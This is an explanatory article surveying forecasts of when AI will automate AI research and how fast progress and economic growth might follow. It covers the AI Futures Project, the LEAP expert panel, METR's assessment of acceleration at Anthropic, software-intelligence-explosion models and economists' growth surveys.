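In April the main reasons were new METR results, a shorter estimated doubling time and Kokotajlo's lower requirement. The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

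Then METR studied Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, because 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

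The team's November forecasts are for a different milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone on the team now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028.

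The new dates come from several quick methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's *research taste*, its ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated give late 2027. The team also ran its existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the median later.

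The February date deserves the least trust. The model's prediction had just proved badly wrong, the team could not establish why, and the filter keeps only simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability. The team published quickly and warns of possible errors, although it doubts that any would overturn the main conclusion.

The underlying evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3.

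The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update went in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also cautions that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the date a long way, which applies to all these extrapolations.

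### Asking people: the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a large group, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and should run until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. When the panel started, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

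The panel receives a new set of questions, or *wave*, about once a month, usually on a theme such as robotics or security. Members give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation. The institute repeats some questions, which lets it see whether members have changed their minds.

Experts on the panel disagree widely, but not along professional lines. In the early waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between types of expert and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists, for example, were not consistently more sceptical than computer scientists. The results are weaker evidence about staff at the leading AI companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of the five the institute counted as leading.

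The AGI question came in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition was demanding. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

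No single test could check all of this, so a panel vote resolves the question. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it happens. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% probability, with a median year of 2047.

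Quoting 2050 without the condition that AGI arrives this century makes the experts sound more confident than they are. They give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s. These figures are rough because they treat a set of median answers as if one person had given them all.

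### How wording changes the answer

Forecasts of how people will vote are easy to misread, and the institute misreported the answers to an early LEAP question. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the closest to reality. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

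In November 2025 readers pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might think that candidate 90% likely to win. Similarly, a panelist would answer 23% whether they were almost certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the rapid scenario or were only making their best guess. The scenario closest to reality also might not match it in every detail. The institute accepted the criticism and revised the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

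The Wave 8 question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that the vote will pass one half. But its answers are still forecasts of what experts will agree on. If AI met every part of the definition in 2040 and the panel argued about it until 2045, the correct answer would be 2045.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to automate every occupation fully, and those respondents gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

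Perhaps "tasks" made people think of tests and "occupations" made them think of surgeons and plumbers. Whatever the reason, AI researchers did not seem to have one settled date in mind. Their answers also changed over time. In the 2022 survey, the date for every task was 2060, thirteen years later than in the newer survey. This inconsistency is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single survey question, including LEAP's.

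### Why the dates are decades apart

LEAP's experts would give a later date than the AI Futures Project even if the two agreed about how AI will progress, because LEAP's milestone is harder to meet. An Automated Coder only has to program, and it can do so inside one company without being released. LEAP's AGI also has to do the work of accountants and lawyers and be on sale within a price limit, and half of the panel has to agree that it qualifies.

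The forecasts also rest on different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with nothing such as government intervention to slow it. Its members were inconsistent about this condition before then. LEAP's panelists forecast what will actually happen, taking into account that a law or a war might delay AGI. The difference affects how the forecasts can be checked. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause. If the companies did, and 2027 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the team's forecast would not count as wrong, because its condition would not have held.

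But definitions and conditions cannot explain the whole gap. TED-AI has to match top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so TED-AI requires more skill. Yet the AI Futures team gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, and the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Bringing a product to market and holding a vote seems unlikely to take more than a decade.

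Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of forecasters. The AI Futures forecasters spend much of their working time on this question and influence one another, as Kokotajlo's choice of doubling time shows. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a project about it. LEAP's panel has a much wider range of views, but its members also answer questions on many subjects other than AI timelines, and some may not follow the latest evidence closely.

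LEAP's experts also answered six months before METR's November report on Anthropic, and the evidence had changed by then. In the same wave, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure almost that high, 3 hours 6 minutes, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests that some experts would give an earlier date than 2050 today, though it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong.

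### The case for later dates

Some arguments for later dates come from inside the AI Futures Project. Lifland moves the model's dates later because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and makes no separate allowance for a shortage of training data. In August Halstead thought the model was too confident, and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. One of his worries was that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its judgement and trustworthiness. Engineers would then still have to check its work, and the growth in uplift would slow.

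Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies to the November update. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then came to doubt that AI help explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not a major cause of the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute speeds up progress 1.24-fold without any more help from AI.

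Tadepalli also thinks staff overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal polls at Anthropic, which METR treated as very loose evidence, reported uplift reached 12x in October. Tadepalli calculated that even 7x would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power. By the same method, this implies an uplift of only 1.3x.

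The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, so the 1.3x leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided. But to close the gap with 7x, GPT-5.2 alone would have to make researchers more than five times as fast, which seems unlikely when Anthropic's heavy users were reporting 1.25x in late 2025. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public tests, although its own figures for research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. Catching up should have been difficult if AI help already decided who led the field, unless DeepMind's unreleased models are still well behind.

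These arguments weaken the case for 2027, but they fall far short of supporting a date as late as 2050. Even if uplift starts at 1.3x, with the gain doubling every five months, an Automated Coder would arrive in about thirty months, in spring 2029. Someone who expects AGI in the 2050s must therefore think that uplift growth will slow sharply, or that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is good at everything else.

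Tadepalli says that people with long timelines usually take the second position. They think progress beyond AI research depends on things that a faster researcher can't simply produce, such as data from other kinds of work. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't studied it closely, and points out that METR's report has no evidence on it either way. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would use it to build better AI and would soon have a TED-AI.

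## How fast would progress go once AI does AI research?

Tadepalli and Mowshowitz disagree about what would follow a Superhuman AI Researcher because they disagree about the strength of a feedback loop. Once AI can do the research that improves AI, better AI leads to more and better research, which leads to better AI.

The loop could run on software alone. Building a chip factory takes years, but a company can apply a better training method to the chips it already owns. Forecasters call a burst of progress driven only by better software a *software intelligence explosion*. Much of the debate about takeoff is over whether one could last on a fixed supply of chips.

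Davidson's 2023 takeoff model covered hardware research, rising spending on chips, and the period in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, concentrates on software after full automation and models that stage in more detail. According to Davidson and Houlden, the research Kokotajlo and Lifland did for AI 2027 instead relied mainly on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help.

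### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Forethought's models summarise the strength of the loop in one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work of a given quality a chip can do, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much new work as the one before, but there are 2^r times as many researchers to do it. Therefore:

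time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

At r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.7 each takes about 1.23 times as long, so progress continues but keeps slowing. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* draws the line in the same place, with accelerating growth possible above 1 and gradual deceleration below it. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

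| r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | about 4,100-fold |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 15 years | about 130-fold |

At r = 1.2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 46 months. That can't happen, so the simple model must leave out something that eventually stops the process. This could be a limit on how efficient software can become, which Davidson and Houlden include as a separate parameter. The simple model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, the difficulty of coordinating a huge workforce, and the time it takes to train each new AI.

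The value of r also doesn't determine how fast progress is at the start, which can matter as much. Suppose software had been getting three times as efficient every year, and full automation suddenly made progress ten times as fast. With r at 0.7, the pace would start to fall at once but would take almost two years to return to its old level. By then software would be over 200 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken nearly five years at the old pace. So although an r below 1 rules out a self-sustaining explosion, progress could still be very fast for a couple of years.

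### Research needs chips as well as researchers

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In the past, the leading companies' staff and chip supply grew together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each, and r depends largely on that split.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for research staff and 1.3 for computing power. If staff account for all the software progress, r is about 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.3, which is enough for an explosion. If computing power instead makes up two-thirds of the input to research, total input grew at 1.15, and the return on staff and computing power together is 0.96. If AI then multiplies the research staff while computing power stays fixed, only a third of the input grows, and the effective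 return falls to about 0.3.

The two-thirds share is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With these growth rates, the effective return would exceed 1 only if computing power made up less than about a sixth of the input. The growth rates are less certain because they come from a rough proxy for one kind of laboratory. They also represent progress as an increase in the number of researchers of the same quality, whereas better AI researchers would also be cleverer.

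Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an index of its forecasting work, says the debate rests on "data and assumptions that are shakier than most people realize". Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to improve them. A company could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much less the teams with smaller budgets discover. Other experiments would separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms, and test whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. The computing-budget experiment would be the most informative about r, but the company would have to leave some of its researchers short of chips.

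A different formula puts a ceiling on the speed of research, however many AI researchers there are. Economists call it a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. If labour *L* and computing power *C* both equal 1 today and carry equal weight, the pace of progress is:

pace = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits the pace. With unlimited labour and no new chips, the first term falls to zero and the pace reaches a maximum of (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 that is 32 times today's pace, in line with the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The maximum is only four times today's pace at ρ = −0.5 and twice today's pace at ρ = −1.

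Small disagreements about ρ therefore lead to different predictions about whether a shortage of chips would prevent a fast takeoff or only end one already under way. At 30 times today's pace, AI companies would make a year of software progress in twelve days. Someone could accept that chips will eventually limit research and still expect AI to improve enormously before then.

### A million researchers can get in each other's way

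Adding researchers may achieve little, even if they have plenty of chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A bakery that doubles its ovens, staff and flour can sell twice as many of the same loaves, but if two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is nearly worthless. To benefit from a million AI researchers, a company has to divide up the problem, prevent duplication and combine the results.

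People get better at working in parallel over time, and AI might too. Takeoff depends on how quickly new technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour and equipment, the limit makes no difference, and the usual conditions for an explosion apply. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly than technology as a whole, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

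Trammell calls this a missing parameter, although Davidson and Houlden already allow for diminishing returns to parallel labour. Trammell adds that the limit can change, so a forecaster has to predict coordination technology as well as the number of researchers. AI systems could coordinate better than people, because they can exchange complete notes in seconds, or worse, because a thousand copies of one model may all produce the same idea.

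The argument applies more to adding researchers than to making each one faster. A scientist who thinks ten times as fast doesn't need to coordinate with nine colleagues. Since AI already works several times faster than people on many tasks, some of the gain from automation would avoid Trammell's limit.

### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model simulates the whole takeoff, starting from the Automated Coder, instead of reducing it to r. At that point a company can have almost any program it wants, so research taste and computing power for experiments become the main constraints. Taste matters because a company that picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. The forecasters estimate that research is roughly four times as productive with a top researcher's taste as with a median researcher's.

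In the model, AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Better taste speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute further. The simulated AI passes the best human researchers, becomes a TED-AI, and then becomes a superintelligence far beyond any human expert. Early evidence from P-Zero Research suggests that Claude Opus 5 already has about as much research taste as human experts, at least on tasks whose answers can be checked. Partly because of this work, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves by about a tenth, while Kokotajlo's was already higher.

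Until August, the model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with each new algorithm. The forecasters now simulate the leading company's training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. They found this omission only after publishing several forecasts, and they accept that there may be others.

The model also leaves out AI's effects on chip design and manufacturing, which would make takeoff faster. Lifland shortens his takeoff forecast to allow for this. Halstead caps the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. Research may also include steps that can't be sped up and that the model omits, so he sets a minimum of six months for the same period in a quarter of his simulations. These limits are guesses, but they show that he considers both a takeoff of a few months and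 one of several years realistic.

Kokotajlo's August median dates for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are about a year apart. According to the team's November forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI, it is also quite possible that AI will go from beating the best AI researchers to matching top experts in nearly every field within a year. The AI Futures Project hopes to update its takeoff forecasts every quarter.

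### What METR found inside Anthropic

These models had little direct evidence to draw on until METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. The access was unusual, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

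METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

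Part of the result depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the unreleased models' scores makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

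The most important question for takeoff is how much of the acceleration AI itself caused. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it at present, but other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are roughly what an outsider would need to estimate r. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers can't check that judgment either.

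METR disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future because it is willing to criticise redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

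Still, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Could AI really have doubled the pace?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be for AI to double the company's rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps.

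Effective compute grows through more training compute and better software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Software progress would have to triple if the two had contributed equally before, or rise 2.5-fold if software had contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

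Next, software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of research labour. Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

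Cotra compares the tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra takes the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's informal poll as some support for the tenfold figure, since the two are close.

But the same calculation can be used against METR's conclusion. Anyone who doubts the tenfold figure, as Tadepalli does, should also doubt that AI caused most of the doubling. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone sped up researchers more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and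 some of his colleagues disagree.

By Cotra's method, exactly doubling researchers' output would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall AI progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's result is a minimum from several months earlier, so the effect today could be much larger. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for the doubling. Nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that the rough doubling of pace that came with reasoning models in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. Each company has therefore sped up once, and perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

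This explanation fits the public data well, including METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it counted all developers. It also fits METR's view that something other than AI helped to start the acceleration. It doesn't rule out METR's judgement that AI is contributing a lot now, which was based on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace over the next year should stay near the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

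Cotra thinks continued acceleration is a reasonable default, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR's measurement alone can't support continued acceleration, since a doubled pace is compatible with an r above or below 1. If researchers and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates give an effective return of only about 0.5 on extra AI labour. A burst of progress would then fade unless companies kept adding chips or AI researchers became much cleverer as well as more numerous. Companies are adding chips quickly, so progress could keep speeding up for some time even if software alone could not sustain it.

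### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth wave of its LEAP survey to find out what people thought of this feedback loop. That wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, almost a year before METR's assessment. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports answers that suggest the typical expert did not expect a takeoff this decade.

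One question used the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, as a sign of whether AI could help improve AI. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

That miss looks worse than it was, because the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, so the new model added only two to what AI could already do. Forecasters also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

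The other questions were about companies. The leading AI companies were worth about $14.2 million per employee in late 2025, and the median expert expected this to reach $20 million by the end of 2030. A much larger rise would seem likely if AI were doing most of the research by then, although falling share prices could hide it. The median expert also gave a 5% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion or more by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

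The median expert expected the capacity of large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Experts also expected people with a year or less of experience to make up about 7% of new hires at 15 top technology companies, roughly the same as now and half the share in 2023. Some panelists blamed AI for the low figure and others blamed the economy, so the hiring question provides limited evidence about AI research, and valuations have a similar problem.

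### Measuring the automation of research directly

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that forecasters extrapolate trends that are easy to measure, such as test scores, when they mainly care about how close AI is to doing AI research. It proposes a more direct measure of this. O\*NET is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, which economists often use to study automation.

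Epoch AI's equivalent for AI research divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and scores each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch's staff drew up the list from published research and their own brainstorming. They have asked readers to point out tasks that they missed or described badly, which people inside the leading companies are best placed to do.

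An average of the sixty scores would be easy to misread. If AI did 58 of the tasks perfectly and could not do the other two, the average would be close to 5, but those two tasks could still delay all the research. The individual scores are more useful because they can show which tasks still depend on people and whether the number of such tasks is shrinking. A company could also publish them without revealing the algorithms and forecasts that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

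## What will AI do to the economy, work and daily life?

A company that automated its own research might soon have far better AI, but other businesses and households would still have to put it to use. Forecasts of the economic effects differ widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with people who think there could plausibly be *explosive growth*, in which world output rises by more than 30% every year. To study these effects, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked economists, and Epoch AI has built an economic model.

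### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Nearly all the economists study AI, growth or technological change. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and about 2.5% of the experts invited ended up in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

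Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, overall and under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it doesn't have to be in wide use. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

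Even the slow scenario includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes, so no scenario fits the view of someone who thinks AI is about to stall. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a similar scenario in the institute's expert panel for treating such advances as a baseline, although forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

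These are the economists' median forecasts, with growth rates averaged over five years:

| US measure | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output (GDP) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
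| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth of the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

Labour productivity is output per unit of work, and total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital can't explain. The overall growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of nine official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, but barely above the recent rate. In their written explanations, economists most often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

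Even the growth forecasts for rapid progress have precedents, since US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts expected faster growth, 5.3% by 2050 if progress is rapid. Small differences in growth add up over 25 years, so on the economists' figures the US economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger with rapid progress than in their overall forecast.

The participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking, so it could stay at 6% while millions leave the workforce. Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate around 10 million jobs by 2050. They compare participation in the rapid scenario with the 59.2% that economists forecast in the slow one, and multiply the gap of 4.2 points by the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. Some of these may not be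 lost jobs, because people might also stop working when a richer economy lets them afford to. Participation could also fall well below the median forecast. The economists' pooled probabilities put the chance of it falling below 45% by 2050 at about one in seven if progress is rapid.

Economists expect wealth to become more concentrated, but they also expect median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from about $80,600 in 2023 to $93,000 in 2050, or $100,000 if AI progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, they expect office and professional jobs to still make up about a fifth of the workforce, which is surprising because the scenario has AI outperforming every paralegal and clerk. They expect manual and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% to 8% of the workforce, and care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57%. Superforecasters expect a larger loss of office jobs, to 16%.

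The study's baseline figures are an early hint of which path the US economy is on. Labour productivity was growing by about 1.9% a year in 2025, close to the 2.0% in the overall forecast for 2030 and well below the 3.2% forecast for the rapid scenario. Labour force participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, roughly a third of the way to the 61% that economists forecast for 2030. These figures are weak evidence, because an ageing population also lowers participation and productivity growth varies from year to year. The rapid scenario also describes AI at the end of 2030, and many of the economists expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its capabilities.

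### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Two people can forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To separate these causes, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' probability distributions and measured the variance of the result, which is how widely it spreads around its average. They then split the variance using a standard rule:

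total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

Each part splits again into the uncertainty that individual economists express and the differences between economists. For GDP growth in 2030 the shares are:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
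| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is therefore individual uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement between economists is about what a given level of AI would do. The same is true of participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.2%.

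In the raw forecasts, a quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of about 7% or less, and a quarter gave it at least 20%. If growth in each scenario matches the median forecast, raising that chance from 7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 percentage points to expected growth in 2030. But even when all the economists assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

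An earlier analysis by Cunningham concluded that people disagree mainly about the AI. The new result is good evidence about these economists, but it doesn't show that Cunningham was wrong about the wider debate. Disagreement about AI progress can add much to the variance in forecasts only if people think progress makes a big difference to growth, and most of these economists don't. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that narrowly beats most workers and the superintelligence the AI Futures Project describes. Two people who picture those different systems would appear to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined different things, but the written explanations they read suggested to them that the effect was limited.

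Their conclusion has some further support. In February 2026, members of the institute's expert panel considered rapid progress more likely than the survey's participants had, but made much the same economic forecasts.

### How GATE produces explosive growth

Epoch AI's model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), starts from computing power instead of opinions. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with four steps:

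1. The world invests part of its output in AI chips and in research on better chips and software. Together these increase effective compute. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
2. Developers use some of the compute to train AI that can do more tasks. Above a threshold, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If full automation took 10,000 times the threshold, each tenfold increase would add about a quarter of the tasks that remained at the start.
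3. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", which do the automated tasks. Their work combines with human labour, machines, buildings and land to produce output.
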